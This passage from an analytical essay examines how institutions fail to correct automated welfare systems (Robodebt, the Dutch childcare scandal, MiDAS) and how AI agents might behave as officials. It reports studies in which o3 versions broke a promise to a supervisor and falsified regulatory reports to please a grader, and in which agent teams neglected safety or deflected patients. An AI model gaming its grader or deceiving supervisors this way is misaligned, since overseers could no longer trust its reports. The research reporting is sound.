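After that, feedback failed at each of the four steps. Many people never noticed the error, or never answered. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. An opinion article in The Canberra Times, *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians*, argued that thousands of people stayed silent because they assumed the welfare agency could not be so badly wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that others could not reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes, so a letter could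 ask for payslips from a job that had ended years earlier.

The department received so many complaints in late 2016 and early 2017 that they strained its systems. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with colleagues in early 2016 and emailed the head of the department about it in January 2017. The royal commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with what she wrote. The minister's office gave journalists information about individual recipients who had complained in public, which the commission called an abuse of power. This would also have shown other recipients that the office might release information about them if they complained publicly.

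The last step, where a reader can change the rule, failed most often. In March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in one recipient's case that averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have put the question before a higher authority. By accepting the loss, it gave up one debt and could keep using the method. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the royal commission concluded that this was a massive systemic failure on which individual rights of review "could make no impression".

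The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had the power to examine the whole system and did so in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the legal advice of 2014 and then explained it away. Its head signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with the law, and the Ombudsman relied on it. For the next two years ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was sound, so the investigation ended up protecting the scheme it was meant to check. In 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services a draft of its advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the bill and never asked for the final version.

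The internal figures gave everyone a reason to continue the scheme. The government had budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings, which helped its plan for a balanced budget. The department told the public that about 80% of its letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Averaging had produced many of those debts, so the figure did not measure how many people owed money. The scheme actually saved about A$406 million. Running it and winding it back cost A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million.

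Two recipients forced the change by suing in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February 2019, and within days the department recalculated her debt. The royal commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging. But the case led the government to consult its own lawyers, who thought in March 2019 that Masterton had a good chance of winning. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that the method was unlawful. On 19 November the minister announced that averaging alone would no longer be grounds for a debt, five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry began.

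Some people died before the correction. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Compensating Robodebt's victims has taken longer than the scheme lasted. A first settlement provided A$112 million on top of refunds. More than half the recipients got less than A$300 each when it was paid in 2022, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The royal commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the class action's lawyers appealed. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, SBS reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The judge described officials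 as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the system started, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

No one has been prosecuted over the royal commission's six referrals to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC (2026) found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC referred neither person to prosecutors because key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

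### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their estimated income and hours of care, and settles the difference after the year ends. Parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years the office applied an all-or-nothing rule to this contribution. Suppose a year of care cost €12,000, and the parent owed €2,000 of that but could prove paying only €1,800. The office could reclaim the entire €10,000 benefit over the missing €200.

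From 2013, a risk model that learned from earlier cases helped choose whom the office examined by scoring applications and sending those with the highest scores to staff. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The model was not the only source of parents' problems. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare, and the policy of all-or-nothing recovery came from people's interpretation of a statute.

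Parents noticed at once, because the tax office was demanding sums that often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and they objected. In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the cases of parents who had used one agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had treated 232 of these families with disproportionate harshness. In March of that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, had written a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

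The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had full authority to change the all-or-nothing recovery rule but upheld it in case after case until October 2019. A parent could therefore complete all four steps and still lose. The court later acknowledged that it had held to the strict reading for too long.

As in Australia, the tax office had a financial incentive to persist. A parliamentary committee found that the business case for its work against benefit fraud required that work to recover its own costs. By that measure, reclaiming €10,000 over a €200 discrepancy counted as a good result.

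Two journalists, one at the newspaper Trouw and one at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept drawing attention to the matter from 2017 onwards. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party. In December 2020 the parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the next month.

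The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many then had to prove further losses through a slow and complicated procedure. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. The Data Protection Authority fined the office €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters, fines that one part of the state in effect paid to another.

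### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment insurance. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court summarized how the claimants who sued said the system worked. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and treat the difference from the actual weekly figures as a sign of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system automatically made a finding of fraud. Most calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

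The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest. If the system wrongly accused someone of taking $1,000, that person owed at least $5,000, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People often learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the time for a normal appeal had run out.

The agency's own review, completed in 2017, concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which people had played some part. Yet while the system was running, the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to about $69 million within a few years, and the agency managed with fewer staff.

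Seven claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court in April 2015. The US Department of Labor, which pays for administering unemployment insurance in every state, was also asking questions. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch. It took two more years to review the old cases, and it refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that victims could claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. There is no public record of criminal charges against any official over MiDAS.

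### How correction came

| System | First known warning | End of the practice | Time between | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A departmental lawyer's advice, 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years | Two recipients' lawsuits, which led the government to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents' and a lawyer's objections, 2014 | October 2019 | About 5 years | Journalists, members of parliament and the Ombudsman, and then a reversal by the highest administrative court |
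| MiDAS | Claimants' appeals, after the launch in October 2013 | August 2015 | Less than 2 years | A federal lawsuit and questions from the US Department of Labor |

None of these systems resembled the AI of 2026. Robodebt did arithmetic, MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules to mismatched records, and the Dutch model only ranked applications for people to examine. None could have read a letter of complaint or drafted a reply. They are good evidence of how offices behave when a machine makes or prepares decisions in bulk, but weak evidence of what more capable machines would do. A system that could read payslips and letters could respond in many more ways than Robodebt, and might never have made Robodebt's basic mistake.

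People deserve much of the blame, too. Australian officials hid legal advice, Dutch managers shelved a memo, and judges upheld a harsh rule. Software didn't make them do so, but it let a few officials apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, so cheaply that the totals looked like success.

In each country, people outside the agency brought about the correction. Some insiders, including Taylor, Palmen and the lawyers at Social Services, saw the problem early but could not stop it. Once a lawsuit threatened the method itself rather than a single debt, the correction came fairly quickly, within nine months in Australia and four in Michigan. Most of the delay came earlier, while the agencies could still treat each objection as an isolated case.

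That delay might easily have been longer. The Federal Court thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the Robodebt class action if Gordon Legal, a private law firm, had not taken it on without a guarantee of payment. Michigan may have been faster partly because its penalties were large enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile and the agency depended on a federal department for money. The Dutch parents were lucky to have a good lawyer and a member of a governing party who kept pursuing the matter.

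So feedback can fail for years in a rich democracy with courts, a free press and an ombudsman, while the agency concerned keeps meeting its targets. Feedback was restored in all three countries, and it brought refunds, public inquiries and, in the Netherlands, the fall of a government. But these cases are famous because somebody exposed them. A system whose errors were smaller, or whose victims never found a lawyer, would be missing from the table, so these three cases don't show how often such failures are corrected.

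### Does AI degrade institutions, and compared to what?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI systems, by design, weaken the rule of law, universities and the free press, and are likely to destroy them. This claim is stronger than any of the cases above can support. They use "institution" to mean the norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine or education, so their subject is wider than a single agency. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* explains that they include automated decision tools as well as chatbots in their argument, and that they think most of the damage happens when AI works as intended.

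Hartzog and Silbey make three charges against AI. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over their thinking no longer learn the work or teach it to their successors. It isolates people from one another. It also short-circuits decisions, and this charge bears most directly on complaints. According to a review by the law professor Paul Horwitz in Jotwell, they believe that institutions adapt because their procedures contain moments when somebody can stop, object and change course, and that automation removes those moments in the name of efficiency.

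Robodebt fits this description. Before it, staff normally used averaging only when other evidence showed that it would give a reliable answer, often with the recipient's agreement. The automated system removed the chance for staff to question the result and put the burden of proof on the recipient. But the scheme's history also shows that such doubts have little effect on their own. Taylor and several lawyers objected, and the government kept issuing debts for years afterwards.

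Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026 with a question about the baseline. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract of his response. AI destroys institutions, Perlman asks, relative to what? He thinks that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be, and that the real ones often fall far short. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. (Horwitz points out that Suffolk has embraced AI with enthusiasm, and that Perlman drafted much of the text with the AI model Claude.)

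Michigan's review is one of the few sources of numbers on Perlman's question. Findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones, which supports Hartzog and Silbey. But 44% of the findings with human involvement were still wrong, so people were a poor safeguard. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached staff probably differed from the others, and the staff used the same system's output.

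Perlman's example of the person without a lawyer also applies to the first two of the four steps. Thousands of Australians paid Robodebt demands because they could not tell that the sums were wrong or did not know how to object. A current AI assistant could have explained the averaging to them and drafted an objection in minutes. It would have helped less with the later steps, because a department that can ignore objections can do so even when there are many more of them, especially if it has software to answer them. But more objections on the same ground would have made it harder for the department to dismiss each one as an isolated case.

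Horwitz sees the disagreement as being about how to treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use separately, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as calling for precaution, because the loss could be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz suspects that AI is speeding up an existing decline in institutions.

The record of the three systems supports Perlman's argument more than Hartzog and Silbey's on the agencies themselves, which were failing people through human choices as much as through software. Hartzog and Silbey's claim is stronger for the outsiders who corrected those failures. They were lawyers, judges, reporters and members of parliament, most of whom work in the institutions that Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken. If AI did to courts and newsrooms what Robodebt did to a welfare office, the next such scheme could run for much longer than five years.

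## What changes when AI agents replace officials

Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands could not stop the schemes they objected to, but each wrote a warning that later became public. An office run by AI agents would need another source of such warnings. The agents might raise objections themselves, or they might correctly apply a bad rule to every case without objecting to it.

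### What officials add to the rules

Teachers, police officers and welfare workers deal with the public in person and make many decisions themselves. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts add up to the policy that people actually experience. Legislators cannot remove this discretion by writing more rules, because many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, and because people want officials to show compassion in unusual cases as well as impartiality. Longer rulebooks may even leave staff with more choice. American welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basics.

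When officials have discretion, an institution can respond before anyone changes a rule. In the southern care agency, 19 of the 20 people who newly needed visits gave up on the application form. A clerk who knew the district might have phoned them and helped them fill it in, which would have raised the agency's response coefficient without any decision by its managers.

Staff can also refuse to cooperate. Lipsky describes workers who think a policy is wrong and respond by staying away, doing the minimum or acting through their union. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer on duty at a Berlin Wall crossing, opened the gates to a growing crowd without orders from his superiors. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society that runs on AI, counts refusal and whistleblowing among the "implicit guardrails" of democracy. For example, most soldiers would not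 fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can attempt. The book predicts that these restraints will disappear once an institution is fully automated. This assumes that AI agents will obey their operators, which is disputed.

### From the front desk to the system designers

Officials who deal with the public began losing discretion long before AI agents existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned them or their college to ask how they were doing. By the early 1980s, the officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. From 1986, clerks only typed in the forms, and a person judged an application only if the student objected. Complaints multiplied, and managers concluded that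 service had suffered.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, though few did. At first the penalty notice did not give the collection agency's telephone number.

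Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Its software designers and legal staff decide how to define a vague term or which records to link, so they make policy much as the old officials did, but without seeing individual cases. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis warned that "digital rigidity" makes public administration less responsive, and proposed hardship clauses, panels of users, and public access to the decision rules.

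*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Front-desk staff kept some discretion in complex cases, because they could still influence the result through the information they entered.

Replacing officials with AI agents could make an institution more responsive or less. A designer can correct a fault for every applicant at once, while a sympathetic clerk can help only the applicants they serve. But the designer has to learn about the fault first, and designers don't deal with applicants directly.

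AI agents could move discretion again. An agent that can read a driver's letter about a missing sign could judge the case on its merits, which the 1990 system could not do. The company that trained the model and the office that wrote its instructions would then influence how the agent used that discretion in every case.

### Agents in a team

Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how such agents behave, although none took place in a public office or compared AI agents with officials.

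In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to see whether a model that behaves well alone still does so when several copies work together. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. However, 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

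In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a team of a project manager and eight coders did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. But capability did not predict the gap in general. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

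Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it once they had noticed. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Another AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels.

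Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even when they were explicitly told to look for safety problems, and so was giving them a shared group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file in it. Dan Davies's rule that people are accountable only for what they can change seems to apply to software as well.

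In a third set of tasks, larger teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent. The same remedy, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. But people who deal with a public office often compete for the same appointments or money, and they may soon send their own agents to do it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements: teams in which each user had a separate agent, and a coordinator, which was a single agent that served everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

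One setting was a fully booked clinic where urgent patients called during the morning. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. When the facts about each case arrived over several calls, teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 70% of urgent patients and the coordinator with 85%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, teams succeeded with 57% and the coordinator with 93%.

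Missing information explained only part of this. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often avoided moving a routine appointment by booking the patient for a day that was too late. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, tended to offer callers a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department instead of the appointment they needed.

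In another setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, and many did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Across all team sizes, Opus 5 teams averaged 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

AI personal assistants that arranged group meals and trips had a simpler problem, which was that they often placed orders before reading the user's special request. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it entered the text that the agent was working from before the order in only 47% to 67% of them, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a block that prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared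 with 46% of reruns without the block. An office could similarly prevent its agents from making decisions until they have read the complaints sent to them.

The coordinator's advantage suggests that a public office would do better with one agent that sees everyone's needs than with a separate agent for each applicant. But the office may not have that choice, since it does not control which agents the public sends.

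### Working for the grader

An agent might also read every message and still serve the wrong purpose. Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their answers. A model can learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers or users want. As long as the grader rewards what they want, this model looks the same as one that learned the intended purpose.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by making the grader's preferences conflict with other people's. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its training, before any safety training, and trained copies of each further on invented memos, articles and textbooks. In the documents for some copies, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the documents for the others,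 these preferences were reversed.

The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewarded honesty |
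|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even when the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader against users on harmless choices of coding style.

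These versions of o3 were never public products, and safety training might have reduced the effect. If some of it survives in the models that governments buy, what gets scored matters a great deal. The UAE's strategy aims to halve the time government operations take. Agents trained or tuned to meet that target might close cases quickly whether or not they had solved anyone's problem. Human officials also learn what their superiors reward, as the Dutch campaign against benefit fraud showed. But a government might find it harder to detect the problem in an AI agent before deploying it, because a model that acts to get high scores can also do well on tests of good behaviour.

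### The case for AI officials

Defenders of AI officials can point out that human officials often treat people unfairly. Lipsky admired the ideals that brought people into public service, but found that large caseloads forced officials to treat clients in bulk, and that some relied on favouritism and stereotypes. Prison guards reported inmates for "silent insolence". Welfare claimants who insisted on their rights risked antagonising the official deciding their case. Dutch grant officials gave less to a woman because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw one student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

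A well-aligned agent, meaning one that reliably acts as its developers and the law intend, would not need to rush through cases. If drivers complained about parking cameras, it could read every complaint, notice that they all concerned a sign hidden by a tree, and alert whoever could have the tree cut back. It could also explain each decision in the driver's own language. It might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than people do. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, but offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward to accept.

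Some evidence supports the more ordinary parts of this case. Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions complied with the law much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial help, because officials relied on it too much. A government that keeps officials only to approve a machine's work could therefore get worse decisions than one that automates fully or not at all.

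The clinic experiment also suggests how quickly an office of AI agents could improve. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A manager could hardly expect every member of a human staff to follow the same instructions by the next morning. *Liberty by Design* warns about automation, but it also proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee far more of what a government does.

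None of this evidence concerns an agent that refuses an unlawful order from the government running it. Resistance would also work differently if the agents were copies of one model. Suppose 100 officials know of an unlawful scheme, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is 87%. If 100 copies of one model replace them and all react alike, the chance of a leak is the same as for a single copy. That might be 2% for a compliant model, which would remove most of the protection, or 98% for a conscientious one, which would strengthen it.

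It also depends on who can change the model. Jäger's superiors could not have replaced him in time. A minister whose AI agent refused an order could switch to another model or rewrite the agent's instructions, unless a law or the supplier prevented it.

### When every agent does its job

An institution may stop responding to human interests even if all its agents are honest and competent. Suppose the southern care agency gives its work to four agents. The applications agent correctly approves the only new form it receives. The scheduling agent adds a visit, and the budget agent reports that costs have hardly risen. When relatives complain, the complaints agent accurately tells them that nobody can have a visit without applying. No agent has made a mistake, but 19 people go without care.

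This could last only if nobody had both a view of the whole agency and the authority to change it. The sepsis experiment makes that seem a realistic danger, but it also suggests a simple remedy. One agent with broad authority and a written specification mostly closed the gap. However, Srinivasan and colleagues knew from the start what a safe result was. A public agency's task changes as people's needs change, so a specification that was right when 100 people needed visits could prevent agents from adjusting when 120 did. Somebody would have to keep revising it, using information from outside the agency's records.

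The agents would also have to err in the same direction. If some were too strict and others too generous, their mistakes would partly cancel out, and unlucky applicants could try again. Bovens and Zouridis noted that the old offices often had both officials who concentrated on the individual and officials who applied the rules mechanically. Copies of one model may lack that variety. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning avoided a road that would have saved them time. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers blame the combination of similar models and shared information.

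Deliberately making agents differ from one another may help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which the nine agents in each group received different random numbers instead of the same one. Total requests for the main resource hardly changed, but requests within groups became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed all their jobs. An office could also use models from several companies, although this would help less if the companies had trained them similarly.

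Finally, correction from outside would have to be weak or slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that each serve their own client sensibly can exhaust a shared resource, and how people have long prevented such losses through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. A regulator could require similar controls of an AI-managed agency, including an agent or a person with the power to halt a harmful rule. Governments may be reluctant to grant that power when the rule appears to save money. The officials who hid the legal advice about Robodebt would have had strong reason to keep such an agent out of the department, because it could have put the scheme's budgeted savings at risk.

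## Institutional sclerosis: how interest groups harden institutions

Like officials, companies, professions and trade unions may want to keep a harmful rule. They defend the rules they profit from, often through organisations that outlive any one government. The American economist Mancur Olson based a theory of national decline on this behaviour. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) argues that such organisations accumulate in any society that stays stable for long enough and slowly take away its ability to adapt, a condition Olson called institutional sclerosis. If he was right, stability can make institutions rigid even without AI.

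### Why small groups organise first

Suppose a million farmers would gain from a tariff on imported grain. One farmer's dues will not decide whether the tariff passes, and if it does, he gets the higher price whether or not he paid. He therefore does best by leaving the lobbying to others, which economists call free riding, and the others can reason the same way. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action*, a dictionary entry, that each member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of whatever his own effort wins for the group, while in a group of a million he gets only a millionth. Three large steelmakers are much better placed to lobby, since each would collect about a third of the gain and would notice if another stopped contributing.

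Large groups can still organise if they find what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish individuals according to whether they contribute. Some unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives, and medical associations offered journals, referrals and insurance. These incentives are hard to arrange and often need luck. In *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, Olson tells how the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a powerful union leader, organised a warehouse in Michigan. He called a strike on a hot June day when a load of strawberries had just arrived, and the managers gave in before the fruit spoiled.

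Groups therefore form slowly. Britain's first modern trade union appeared in 1851, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began, according to *How Rich Countries Die* (2009), a summary of Olson's book. Groups also rarely disband, because their officers have jobs and power to protect. Olson thought little short of violent upheaval would remove them.

Olson named consumers, taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor as groups that never organise. The unemployed cannot make union membership a condition of employment, and they have no common workplace to picket. Most citizens also have little reason to study the rules that cost them money. One voter in a million gets a millionth of the benefit of a better policy but has to do all the work of finding out which policy is better. Olson called this rational ignorance.

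### The arithmetic of a favour

An organised group can lobby for policies that make the whole economy grow, or for a larger share of what the economy already produces. A group whose members earn 1% of national income gets about 1% of the gains from general growth, but all of the gains from its own subsidy or tax loophole.

Suppose such a group can win a rule worth $10 million to its members, but the rule makes the economy less efficient and lowers national income by $400 million. The members bear 1% of that loss, or $4 million, and come out $6 million ahead. The rule would leave them worse off only if the loss to national income passed $1 billion, 100 times what the rule brings them. In general, a group with a share *s* of national income gains from a rule as long as the loss to society is less than 1/*s* times what the rule brings the group.

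Olson was less worried about very broad organisations, which he called encompassing, because of the same formula. A federation whose members earned a third of national income would lose from the $10 million favour once the damage passed $30 million. He thought some organisations in Scandinavia and West Germany were broad enough to show this kind of restraint. *How Rich Countries Die* applies the reasoning to the US House of Representatives, where a district receives all the benefit of a local project and pays roughly 1/435 of the cost.

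A selfish group would tolerate damage of up to 100 times its own gain, but actual favours may do much less. Rival lobbies, officials and voters would probably resist a rule that destroyed $1 billion to hand over $10 million. But Olson expected the typical favour to cost society more than it brought the group. In Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, he compared interest groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who break more than they carry away.

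### Do older societies grow more slowly?

Olson drew nine implications from his premises, and researchers have mostly tested three. Implication 2 is that stable societies with fixed borders accumulate more cartels and lobbies over time. Implication 4 is that these organisations, on balance, lower a society's income and efficiency and make its politics more divisive. Implication 7 is that "distributional coalitions", Olson's term for groups that seek a larger share, reduce growth by slowing how quickly a society adopts new technology and moves resources when conditions change.

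He tested them on the American states. He counted a state's age from the year it became a state, or from the end of the Civil War for former Confederate states, whose institutions he thought had started afresh. Older states had more labor union members and grew more slowly, and states with more union members had slower income growth.

Olson's result, based on data from the 1960s, did not hold up well over a longer period. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), followed the states through the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older ones grew more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might predict small ones. The main difficulty was migration. The growth that people brought by moving west supports Olson only if they moved because the economy there was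 free of old lobbies, rather than for the climate. Oates and Wallis could support his hypothesis only by attributing all of the migration to the forces he described.

Comparisons between countries have given Olson's theory more support. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reviewed more than 50 statistical tests and national histories and concluded that they supported the theory generally but not universally. Bischoff's *Model uncertainty, political learning, and institutions* assessed the same literature separately for each link in the theory and found weaker support. Most studies found that countries with long periods of stability grew more slowly. But the evidence that stability produces more interest groups was mixed and depended on how researchers defined stability. Most of the studies that counted interest groups directly found little or no evidence that having more of them slowed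 growth.

Stable countries might grow slowly for reasons other than lobbying. Germany and France lost much of their capital in the Second World War, and an economy that is rebuilding factories grows fast for a while, whatever has happened to its lobbies. In Bischoff's explanation, parties and voters learn by trying policies out because they do not fully understand the economy, and parties in a long-stable country start from a worse position when conditions change.

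Other studies are equally divided. Coates and Heckelman (2003), in *Interest Groups and Investment*, used counts of interest groups in 42 countries and found support for the view that interest groups reduce investment in the rich countries of the OECD, but a different effect elsewhere. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, presented evidence that associations can improve economic performance. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, pooled the results of earlier tests and suggested that the theory is too broad for statistics alone to confirm or refute. After nearly four decades of testing, the evidence for a link between stability and slow growth looked stronger than the evidence for Olson's explanation of it.

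### From slow growth to neglect

Even if the theory were fully confirmed, it would be about growth and adaptation. It would not show that institutions stop responding to people, because Olson's coalitions consist of people, and an institution they have captured still responds closely to them.

His account of who never organises supplies part of what is missing. The southern care agency pays four local firms $50 a visit for 100 visits a day, or $5,000. Need rises to 120 visits, and this time the government raises the budget to $6,000 a day, enough to cover them all at the old price. Meanwhile, the four firms have won a rule that only companies with a certificate may provide care, and no other company has one. They raise their price to $60. The agency now spends $6,000 a day on 100 visits, and its response coefficient is 0. Each firm takes in an extra $250 a day, more than $90,000 a year, which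 is enough to justify paying a lobbyist to defend the rule. The 20 people without care do not organise against it, because they do not know one another and most have never heard of the certificate.

This is capture, with a low coefficient for most people and a high one for a few. An institution could also become unresponsive to nearly everyone if so many groups gained a say that nobody could change anything. Olson expected coalitions to decide more slowly than their members would alone, and to have crowded agendas. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* illustrates this with the journalist Ezra Klein's account of parklets, small seating areas that replace parking spaces. Klein thought it reasonable to consider fire safety, disabled access and the transport agency's lost revenue, but the process led to "an outcome everyone kind of hates".

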